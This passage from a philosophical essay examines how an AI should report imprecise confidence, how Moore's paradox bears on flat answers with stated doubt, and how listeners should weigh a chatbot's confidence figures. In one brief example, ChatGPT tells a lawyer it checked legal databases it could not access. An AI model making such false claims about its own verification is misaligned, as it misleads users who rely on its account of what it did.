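Suppose the model's credence is imprecise, indeterminate or unknown, but in each case lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The model could report this in four ways.

A speaker can **give the whole range**. "I am between 70% and 90% sure" is sincere in all three conditions, but its usefulness depends on the decision. A curator who needs a 60% chance before printing a label can go ahead, while one who needs 80% can't tell whether to print. Very wide ranges are seldom useful. Lyon describes an urn with 30 black balls and 70 that are red or blue in unknown proportions. The range for drawing a blue ball is 0% to 70%, which fits the evidence but gives a gambler little help. A range can also be too exact, since a speaker who can't defend 80% against 81% may be no better at defending 70% as a lower limit. A sincere range can also mislead, as 70% to 90% does here, because the model's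 record of 55% lies outside it.

The model could give a point inside the range, such as "I am 73% sure." A curator can use that figure directly, but it suggests that the model can distinguish 73% from 72%. If the model's credence is imprecise, it has no credence of exactly 73% to report. If its credence is indeterminate, nothing makes 73% right rather than 74%. If its credence is unknown, 73% could be correct only by luck. "About 80%" is better because listeners expect round numbers to be approximate. Ulmer and colleagues add that vague words can be an advantage when no precise probability is available.

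A speaker can also choose a point in a principled way. A cautious forecaster might pick the figure whose worst expected penalty is lowest. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, that figure is 70% for this range. Its expected penalty is at most 0.21, while the penalty for 80% can reach 0.22. But a listener who hears "70%" can't tell that the speaker chose it out of caution.

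**The model can report only what holds for every credence in its range.** Every credence from 0.70 to 0.90 makes 1887 more likely than not, so the model can sincerely say "Probably 1887" without settling on a number. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, under which a model answers only if the lowest probability for one option is higher than the highest probability for any other. The treaty model would answer, because no other year can have a probability above 0.30. A model asked about the urn would not, because red and blue could each have any probability from 0 to 0.70. Saying only "probably" loses information, since a model whose credence ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 would say the same.

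The model could **describe the disagreement** by saying, "I usually answer 1887 and rate it at 90%, but I give another year in 30 runs out of 100." This is sincere in all three conditions and shows the curator that the 90% needs checking. But the model can't observe its other runs, so a developer would have to supply the figures. A developer who can do that can also supply the 55% record, which is more useful to the curator than either of the other numbers. The description is also too long to attach to every sentence of an answer.

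### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty only if they state their actual credence. To train a model to give honest ranges in the same way, a developer would need a strictly proper score for ranges. Under such a score, a model whose credence ran from 0.70 to 0.90 would get its best expected score only by reporting exactly that range.

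Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that such a score can't be strictly proper if it is a single real number and varies continuously with the forecast. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce can't hold both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should sometimes be imprecise.

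Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion from three conditions on measures of accuracy:

- Extension: for precise credences, the measure agrees with a plausible ordinary measure, which changes smoothly as the credence changes.
- Boundedness: scores run from 0, for complete inaccuracy, to 1, for complete accuracy.
- Probabilistic Admissibility: no rival state dominates a credence made up of probability functions, where dominating it means being at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in some case.

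The proof matches the range with an equally accurate precise credence. Let accuracy be 1 minus the Brier penalty, and suppose the range from 0.70 to 0.90 scores 0.96 if the year was 1887. A precise credence of 0.80 also scores 0.96 in that case, and 0.36 if the year was different. If the range scored more than 0.36 in the second case, it would dominate 0.80, and if it scored less, 0.80 would dominate it. The third condition excludes both, so the range must also score 0.36. The same argument works for any score the range could receive if the year was 1887, because a precise credence can have any score from 0 to 1. An interest in accuracy therefore can't require anyone to adopt the range.

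Joyce's response is to stop measuring the accuracy of imprecise credences with a single number. Schoenfield's second theorem, for this case, replaces Extension and Boundedness with Strong Extensionality, which makes accuracy depend only on the credences in the claims and on whether the claims are true. Someone whose credence in both heads and tails runs from 0.05 to 0.95 is then equally accurate however the coin lands, and so is someone whose credence in each is 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 for one outcome, it would be more accurate for both and would dominate 0.5, so the range is never more accurate. This proof covers only ranges centred on 0.5, so it doesn't apply to the treaty model's range.

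Defenders of imprecise credences can accept the theorems and deny that accuracy is all that matters, as Schoenfield recognises. They might say that a credence should also reflect how specific the evidence is. Others look for different ways to assess accuracy. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures do recommend imprecision, but only in combination with particular rules for making decisions. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield propose an approach based on guessing, on which a person may move from an imprecise credence to a precise one without new evidence, but not the other way round. This would allow a speaker with a range to settle on a point, but not to claim that the evidence determined the choice.

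In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider which single forecasts would be best according to at least one probability in the speaker's set, rather than scoring the range directly. Under any strictly proper score, these forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set, so a full list of them reveals the set. But the score applies to each forecast separately, so a developer still has to give the model a reason to list them all honestly. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes scores for cases where the forecaster and the decision-maker can communicate.

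A developer could instead check the model's ranges against how often its answers are right. Answers given with a range of 70% to 90% should be right between 70% and 90% of the time. A model could pass this test by always giving a range of 0% to 100%, so the developer would also have to reward narrow ranges. That reward could lead the model to report a narrower range than its credence justified.

### How the norms treat such a speaker

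Suppose the model's credence is imprecise and runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The first five rows give the verdicts of the norms of assertion on "I am 73% sure" and "I am between 70% and 90% sure", read as statements about the model's own confidence. The next two rows treat the figures as probabilities that the speaker expresses or asserts.

| Norm | "73%" | "Between 70% and 90%" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Improper, as it is false | Proper |
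| Knowledge | Improper, as it is false | Proper if the model knows its own state |
| Belief | Proper only if the model mistakenly believes it | Proper if the model believes it |
| Reasonable belief | Proper only if the mistake is reasonable | Proper if the model has good grounds |
| Positional | Improper, as the model can't know it | Proper if the model knows its own state |
| Expressivist | Improper, as the model lacks this credence | Proper |
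| Moss | Improper, as the model doesn't believe it | Proper only if the credence amounts to knowledge |
| Commitment | The model must answer "Why not 74%?" | The model must defend both limits |

If a speaker has a definite credence but doesn't know what it is, reporting "73%" may satisfy the truth norm by luck but still breaks the knowledge norm. If the speaker's credence is indeterminate, the truth norm may not settle whether reporting "73%" is permissible, because there is no fact about whether that is the right number.

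Answering "1887" without stating a confidence raises a different problem. Suppose the belief norm requires a credence above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, every credence in the range is high enough for belief, and the model may answer. If it is 0.80, only some are, so we need a further rule to decide whether the model may say "1887". The truth norm avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the answer is true.

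## Flat answers joined to stated doubt

A model could give both a flat answer and a confidence report: "It was 1887, but I'm only 55% sure." Both halves could be true, but they sound odd together, which is a mild form of Moore's paradox. G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence isn't a contradiction, since people forget where they have been, and a friend could say the same thing about Moore without sounding odd. Moore explained, in a passage *Assertion and Belief* quotes, that people who assert something imply that they believe or know it at the time. The second half therefore denies what the first half implied.

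### How much certainty the norm would have to require

The belief norm turns Moore's explanation into a rule that a speaker who doesn't believe they went may not assert that they did. The knowledge norm also rules out asserting the sentence, but for a different reason. A speaker must know the whole sentence, and so must know each half. Knowing the first half involves believing it, which makes the second half false, and nobody can know something false.

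The belief norm allows someone to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is," because a person can believe both that it is raining and that they don't know it. The knowledge norm forbids the sentence, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. The sentence sounds bad, and many philosophers take that as evidence for the knowledge norm. But "It is raining, but I'm not absolutely certain that it is" sounds bad too, so the same reasoning would support a norm that requires absolute certainty, which most philosophers think is not necessary for knowledge.

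| What follows "It is raining, but…" | Belief norm explains the oddity | Knowledge norm explains it | Certainty norm explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't believe it" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know it" | No | Yes | Yes, if certainty implies knowledge |
| "I'm not absolutely certain" | No | No | Yes |
| "I wouldn't bet my life on it" | No | No | Only if certainty means being willing to bet your life |

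Mandelkern and Dorst use the last two rows against the whole argument. A norm strict enough to explain the oddity in those rows would forbid nearly everything people say, including statements about where they parked the car. So the oddity must have another source, which probably explains the "I don't know" sentences as well.

Defenders of strong norms can reply that the standard for "certain" rises when someone mentions certainty, so speakers might be certain enough to make a claim but no longer certain once the word comes up. Mandelkern and Dorst answer with two conversations. In the first, Susanne says that her car is around the corner, and when Jacopo asks whether she is absolutely certain, she can say "No, of course not" and stand by her claim. In the second, Catherine says that she is *sure* John will bring Indian food. If she answers the same question with "No, of course I'm not certain",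 she has reversed herself. If mentioning certainty were enough to raise the standard, her answer should sound as harmless as Susanne's. Speakers also can't stand by a claim after admitting that they don't even think it is true, which suggests that assertion is more closely tied to belief than to certainty.

### Acting as if certain

The game-show contestant who admits not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, and then guesses 1760, is a further problem for the knowledge norm's explanation. Even on the show, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" sounds wrong. If it sounded wrong only because the speaker lacks knowledge, the guess alone would sound wrong too, and it doesn't. The speaker's state of mind being irrelevant can't be the explanation either, since "The war started in 1760, and I'm sure of that" sounds fine.

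Van Elswyk's proposal that a flat sentence contains a silent "I know" would explain the clash, but Mandelkern and Dorst object that it would also make the plain guess unacceptable, because the contestant would be claiming to know the year just after saying they don't.

They tentatively suggest a rule they call Epistemic Posturing, under which a speaker asserting *p* should act as if absolutely certain of *p*. The speaker doesn't have to *be* certain, and needs to keep up the pretence only during the speech act. They therefore find nothing wrong with "The war started in 1760. I don't know if that's right," because the speaker expresses the doubt in a separate speech act, after the pretence is over.

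Orders seem to follow a similar rule. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd, even though people may give orders without knowing that anyone will obey, as when a kidnapping victim shouts "Let me go!" Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such rules should exist, and that so far their rule only summarizes the examples.

In *Assertion and Certainty*, Dinges (2023) argues that to assert *p* is to propose that everyone in the conversation act as if they were absolutely certain of *p*. Dinges explains that people can make this proposal without being certain, but that voicing doubt defeats it. If a chatbot tells the museum curator "It was 1887", it proposes that they both treat the date as settled, perhaps by printing it on a label. If it adds "but I'm only 55% sure", it gives the curator a reason to refuse.

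The two accounts seem to differ over whether a speaker can give a flat answer and state doubt in the next sentence. Epistemic Posturing allows it. But a proposal normally stands until someone accepts, rejects or withdraws it, so doubt in the next sentence should still undermine the proposal. Dinges could say that the second sentence withdraws the proposal and leaves the year as a mere suggestion. That would explain why the contestant's two sentences sound acceptable together, but it would also mean the speaker has taken something back.

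### One sentence or two fields

On both accounts, "It was 1887, but I'm only 55% sure" is defective. Adding "probably" repairs it, because "It was probably 1887" is already hedged. Leaving out the verb may also help. Mandelkern and Dorst accept "Joe, but I'm not sure he will" as a reply to "Who do you think will win the race?", and suggest that the speaker has left out "I think". By the same reasoning, an AI asked "When do you think they signed it?" could reply "1887, but I'm only 55% sure."

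Now suppose an application displays the reply in two fields: "Answer: 1887" and "Confidence: 55%". There are at least three ways to read it.

On the first reading, the answer field is an ordinary assertion, and the confidence field indicates that the model isn't in a position to make it. The display is then a version of Moore's paradox. Under the knowledge norm, disclosing the doubt doesn't excuse the assertion.

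On the second reading, the answer is a guess and the figure reports the model's confidence in it. The answer field resembles the host's demand for a year, because the reader can see that the form requires an entry. "1887" also isn't a full sentence, so it is more like "Joe" than "Joe will win." The guess is proper if 1887 is the model's best answer, and the figure has to meet a separate standard.

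The third reading treats the display as one hedged claim, in which "55%" cancels the implication of knowledge that "1887" would have by itself. Van Elswyk's positional norm would then require the model to be 55% sure. If the treaty model's credence is 0.70, the display is improper, even though 55% matches the model's record.

That last problem disappears if the figure comes from someone other than the model. A developer could fill in the confidence field using the model's track record. The display would then combine the model's answer with the developer's estimate of how often such answers are right, and one speaker can doubt what another has said without paradox. But a reader who sees only the word "Confidence" will probably assume that both fields come from the model.

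### What people accept

Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, tested Moore-type sentences in six experiments with 600 participants. People found "It is raining, but I don't think that" more acceptable than the contradiction "It is raining, but it isn't", and less acceptable than "It is raining, but it's okay." The order was the same whether the sentences came from a person or from an artificial agent such as ChatGPT. Participants noticed the clash in a chatbot's sentences even though philosophers may doubt that a chatbot can assert or believe anything.

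The sentences became more acceptable when the first half reflected someone else's point of view. "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't" is easier to accept because the first half can report the timetable. Even so, they never became as acceptable as ordinary sentences. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández conclude that the oddity is a by-product of mind-reading, because listeners work out what the speaker thinks and find that the two halves don't fit. This suggests that a chatbot should name a source it doubts. "The catalogue gives 1887, but I think that's wrong" makes clear whose view each half reports, which the reader would have to guess from "It was 1887, but I think that's wrong."

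Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner used the paradox to find out which attitudes moral statements express. Their preregistered study had 1,200 participants, according to Bauer (2026) in *Talk*. It varied the kind of moral term, whether the term was positive or negative, whether the sentence was in the first or third person, and whether the attitude was belief or disapproval. If "Murder is wrong" expressed disapproval the way "It's raining" expresses belief, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as bad as Moore's sentence. Participants largely accepted that someone could call an action wrong without disapproving of it. Willemsen and Baumgartner conclude that moral statements don't express disapproval in that way.

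Experimenters could use the same test to find out what a flat "1887" expresses, by following it with "I don't believe it", "I'm not certain" or "I'm only 55% sure" and comparing the ratings. Mandelkern and Dorst rely on their own judgements about such sentences. The 55% version may be less objectionable than the others, because someone who is 55% sure still leans towards the claim, whereas someone who says "I don't believe it" rejects it.

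### What language models accept

*Assertion and Belief* gave similar tasks to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open language models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. It combined each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", with three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". The prompt presented each statement as sincerely made by a person called Robin. The models judged whether the statement made sense and, in a separate task, rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. They did both tasks with and without written reasoning.

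All the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do, except Haiku when it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered acceptance in every family, but by very different amounts. After reasoning, Qwen and Haiku rejected the sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time. Rewording the second half, or inserting a remark about another gate between the halves, didn't raise acceptance in any family, so the models weren't just matching a familiar string of words.

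They also accepted the sentences far more often, on average, when Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. The classroom setting alone can't explain this. In the same setting, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it.

A second set of tests, with 50 of the propositions, checked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what a speaker may say. The models rated how likely Robin was to make each of four statements in 12 situations, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and whether she was asserting anything. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

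As speakers, Qwen, Gemma and Haiku fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm, while the K2 models fitted both equally well when they reasoned. The norms differ in the case of Robin, who has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Only the justification norm allows her to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Three of the four K2 models allowed this statement when they reasoned, while nearly all the other models ruled it out.

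As listeners, most of the models didn't apply the rule they had followed as speakers. They often attributed Moore's sentence to situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would never say it. They did this for 2% to 34% of such situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and for 27% to 58% with reasoning.

When the prompt gave no background, 70% of the models' written reasoning texts cited a rule about assertion or the paradox itself and rejected the sentence. In the skywalk case, and in another where Robin reads her notes aloud, the models mostly accepted the sentence by interpreting it differently, for example as an inner conflict or a report of what the notes said. In the skywalk case, Haiku cited the rule in every text and rejected the sentence because of it in about half, although the context made the sentence acceptable. None of the texts worked from Robin's evidence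 and beliefs to what she could assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the mismatch in the ratings.

All of these judgements concern a human speaker, so they don't show whether a model avoids such clashes in its own answers, or whether its "1887" follows a belief norm. The tests also left out sentences with "I don't know". The results still give developers a reason for caution when they use one model to grade another's confidence reports. A grader that applies a memorised rule might mark "1887. I'm only 55% sure" as incoherent, and so penalise a model for disclosing its doubt.

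### Designing an answer with a confidence figure

If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, the doubt should have its own sentence or field instead of following "but". Labelling the first field "Best guess" would also favour the second reading over the first. The label matters more as the figure falls. "Best guess: 1887. Confidence: 40%" is clear, but "It was 1887. I'm 40% sure" presents the date as settled even though the stated confidence implies that it is more likely wrong than right.

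Reporting confidence in a separate field can't fix an answer whose wording already expresses certainty. "It was definitely 1887" followed by "Confidence: 55%" is contradictory, because "definitely" expresses certainty and 55% indicates substantial doubt. A developer who adds a confidence field therefore also has to check the wording of the answer, particularly if different parts of the system produce the answer and the score.

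The confidence figure also has to stay with the answer. If another program copies only the answer field into a catalogue, the catalogue's readers see a flat "1887" without the warning that made it acceptable. Storing "possibly 1887" in the answer field would be safer, because the hedge would be copied along with the date.

Longer answers need a figure for each doubtful claim. Suppose the model names the two states, the city and the year, and ends with "Confidence: 55%". If only the year is in doubt, the curator may waste time checking the states, or may ignore the figure as a general disclaimer. "Year: 1887 (similar answers have been right 55% of the time)" shows which claim is doubtful and that the figure measures the accuracy of past answers rather than how sure the model is.

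## How listeners should respond to an AI's stated confidence

Suppose a museum curator has narrowed the treaty's date to 1887 or 1889. An old exhibition label favours 1889, so the curator's credence in 1887 is 0.30. The treaty model then outputs, "I am 90% sure it was 1887." How much the curator should change that credence depends on whether people may take such a report at face value or must first find out how reliable its source is.

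### Taking the model's word for it

Philosophers call anything people tell one another "testimony". On one view, hearers may believe testimony unless they have reason not to. Van Elswyk extends this view to hedged statements. By default, hearers may adopt the epistemic position the speaker signals or a weaker one, but not a stronger one. If told "It was 1887, I believe", the curator may believe that the treaty dates from 1887. If told "It's possible that it was 1887", they may only treat that year as a possibility. By the same reasoning, "I am 90% sure" would entitle the curator to a credence of up to 0.90.

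This limit applies to what testimony supports by itself. Suppose a colleague often says "probably" about things they know. A curator who is aware of this habit can reasonably conclude from the colleague's "Probably 1887" that the date was 1887.

Reductionists about testimony hold that a report is evidence like any other, so hearers need their own grounds for thinking it reliable. The two views agree about a curator who knows the model's 55% record, because that record counts against accepting its stated 90% confidence, but they disagree about a curator who doesn't know the record.

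Van Elswyk's default depends on social norms that make speakers reliable. People internalise the norm against overstating what they know, criticise those who break it, and avoid cooperating with people with bad reputations. It isn't clear that any of this affects a chatbot, and Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for one. Training might make a model's reports reliable instead, and an opponent of reductionism could say that the curator needn't know how. But the reports would still have to be reliable, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average.

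### Three ways to use "90%"

The simplest response is for the curator to adopt the model's stated confidence and move from 0.30 to 0.90. This is right if the model's 90% accurately reflects all the evidence, including the label and everything else the curator knows. The curator's 0.30 then adds no information. Adoption works best when the model's evidence includes the curator's, so the two don't need to have independent evidence.

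If each has evidence that the other lacks, the curator should combine the two. In 2016 Kenny Easwaran and three co-authors proposed a rule for this. If the hearer's credence is *p* and the speaker's is *q*, the hearer's new credence is

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

For the curator, this gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79. The rule multiplies the curator's odds on 1887, which are 3 to 7, by the model's odds of 9 to 1. It treats the model's odds as a measure of how strong its evidence is. That is correct if the model started with even odds on the two years, updated rationally on its evidence, and has evidence independent of the curator's. Independent here means that, given the true date, the evidence one of them has doesn't help predict the evidence the other has. If the model's training data included the text of the label, multiplying would count the label twice.

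The curator can also ignore the model's figure and use its record. Suppose the 55% record also holds for questions with two candidate dates, and that each candidate is right half the time before anyone consults the model. This second figure is the base rate. The curator then uses the same formula with 0.55 in place of 0.90:

0.30 × 0.55 ÷ (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45) ≈ 0.34.

The curator moves by only four points and still favours 1889. This rule requires the model's record on similar questions, a known base rate, and independence between the curator's evidence and the model's answer given the true date, but it doesn't require the model to be rational or sincere.

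The three rules give different results for curators who start elsewhere:

| Starting credence in 1887 | Adopt the report | Multiply the odds | Use the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Multiplying can leave a curator more confident than either party was before, as in the last row. That is reasonable when two independent sources agree.

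How much a listener should update depends heavily on the base rate and also on the number of alternatives. If claims of this kind were true 70% of the time, a report from a model that was right only 55% of the time would be evidence *against* 1887, and the curator's confidence in that year should fall from 0.30 to 0.18. Suppose instead that the curator's other 0.70 were spread evenly over the remaining 99 years of the century, and that the model's errors were too. The model would then be very unlikely to name 1887 by mistake, so even with a 55% success rate, its report should raise the curator's confidence from 0.30 to 0.98. Real errors tend to cluster around plausible years, so the right figure would usually be lower. A success rate is therefore of limited use unless the listener also knows what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

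### Why the listener's confidence can differ from the speaker's

Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, use similar arithmetic against a traditional view of testimony. On that view, a speaker who knows something can pass it on by telling others, and hearers can't gain knowledge from testimony unless the speaker or an earlier source had it. If knowledge requires a credence above some threshold, then on this view the hearer's credence should end up above it exactly when the speaker's is.

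Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this, because the result also depends on where the hearer starts. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. A speaker with a credence of 0.90 is above it, but the curator who starts at 0.30 reaches only 0.79. A hearer can also reach the threshold when both started below it. In Jäger and Shackel's example, a hearer with a credence of about 0.73 listens to a speaker with a credence of 0.60 and reaches 0.80, so the hearer may now know something that neither of them knew before.

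A defender of the traditional view could say that a hearer who really trusts an expert should set aside their own doubts and adopt the expert's credence. This is reasonable if the expert has already considered the hearer's evidence, but often the expert hasn't. Van Elswyk's limit still holds, because the hearer who reaches 0.80 relies on their own evidence as well as the testimony.

Jäger and Shackel's calculation assumes that the hearer regards the speaker as an authority, meaning that the hearer's estimate of the speaker's chance of being right equals the speaker's own credence. A curator who knows the 55% record can't assume this about the treaty model, so even 0.79 is too high for them.

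### Sincere reports that mislead and insincere ones that inform

Suppose the treaty model's credence really is 0.90. Its report is then sincere, but a curator who has no other evidence and adopts it will be 35 points more confident than the record justifies. Now suppose a second model's credences match its record, but it always states 20 points more than its credence. Its "90%" is insincere, but a curator who knows this can subtract 20 points and get an accurate 70%.

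Sincerity, a belief-relative standard, therefore doesn't determine how much a listener can learn from a report. Calibration, a world-relative standard, doesn't either, as Yona and colleagues illustrate with a model whose stated confidence is always 0.6. Listeners need a stable connection between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and they need to know what that connection is.

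People can learn such a connection from experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its success. The simulated AI was right half the time in all four versions.

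| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

All four kinds of report were equally informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the claims correctly in any version. But the reversed version was harder to use, and 44% of participants still hadn't learned its pattern by the later trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the others.

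Li and Steyvers described how participants interpreted a stated confidence with the equation

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability *q* is the natural logarithm of *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). The number *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents sensitivity to its confidence. The estimated starting averages were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. With those values, people would treat a stated 90% as about 89%, which is very close to adopting it. They would treat a stated 50% as about 65%.

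### Why a chatbot's record is hard to learn

The curator is worse off than Li and Steyvers's participants because nobody reveals the right date after each answer. People can still assess a source in other ways, but Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that most of these work badly for chatbots.

People often trust writers who sound like experts, because someone who learns how physicists talk usually learns some physics too. This reasoning fails for chatbots, which can write fluently in an expert's style whether or not the content is true. Their reassurances can also be baseless. Magnus gives the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access.

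Another approach, testing a source on something familiar and then trusting it on related questions, works better for people than for AI. It works for people because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where ours does. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science well and then give a terrible account of a closely related but obscure thesis. In one exchange, it attributed the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Similarly, a curator who checked the model on famous treaties would learn little about its reliability on minor ones.

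A single correction for overconfidence won't work for every question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were more overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on the easiest. A listener who always subtracted 20 points from a model's stated confidence would trust its answers to the easiest questions too little and might still trust its answers to hard ones too much.

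In the later trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that two models stated was a very good guide to which answers were right. Magnus's further claim, that a chatbot's expressions of confidence have no connection to the claims it makes, therefore doesn't hold in general. The strength of the connection varies between models and subjects, and a user usually can't tell how strong it is in a particular conversation.

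Consulting more chatbots helps less than it seems to. Magnus thinks that asking several, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. Two models that learned from the same texts may repeat the same mistake, so treating their reports as independent could make the curator overconfident. Multiplying the curator's odds by two separate 90% reports, for example, would raise their credence from 0.30 to 0.97. Easwaran and co-authors allow for this overlap by raising each speaker's odds to a power. With a power of 0, a report from a second chatbot that has no new evidence leaves the curator's credence unchanged. Similarly, if ten historians all say 1887 because one model told them so, the curator should count their answers as one report.

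### What readers do with confidence reports

Models can have information about their own errors that doesn't reach the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. That measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

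Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and their wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't help them identify errors. In the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging the model's accuracy.

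But matching the wording didn't help readers answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The curator can learn from a hedge that 1887 is doubtful, but needs another source to find a better date.

Confidence reports had much less effect in a larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 5,151 participants, all American AI users, saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources with hedged or confident wording. Participants shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on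 average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. People who took the percentages literally would have rated the 85% and 30% answers much further apart. Seeing only one example may have weakened the effect, because participants had nothing to compare it with.

Participants may also have disagreed about what the figures meant. In separate interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. People also interpret confidence words inconsistently. Ulmer and colleagues report that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes a serious condition, such as deafness, than when it describes a milder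 one that is equally common.

When participants in the large experiment learned that an answer was wrong, they also lost more trust in the chatbot if it had expressed high confidence. This gives users some protection against repeated overconfidence, but only if they discover the errors.

People don't combine advice with their own beliefs as the multiplicative rule recommends. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to advice when they don't know the process that produces it (the "data-generating process", or DGP). They asked 377 Americans for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants moved most when the advice contradicted a belief they held very confidently, and less when they had been unsure.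 Under the multiplicative rule, the unsure person should move more, since a 90% report should move someone who starts at 0.50 by 40 points and someone who starts at 0.05 by 27. About half the participants received information on the AI's accuracy, and the pattern was the same with or without it.

One of the rules that fitted better assumes that people move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the advice. The advice had no confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to advice given with 90% confidence.

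People who are sure of themselves may still keep their original answer. In a small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with an AI on 206 occasions. They switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. This is compatible with Kovach and colleagues' result, since someone can move their estimate from 0.05 to 0.30 and still give the same answer.

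Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them use it better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining the AI's uncertainty didn't change their confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI.
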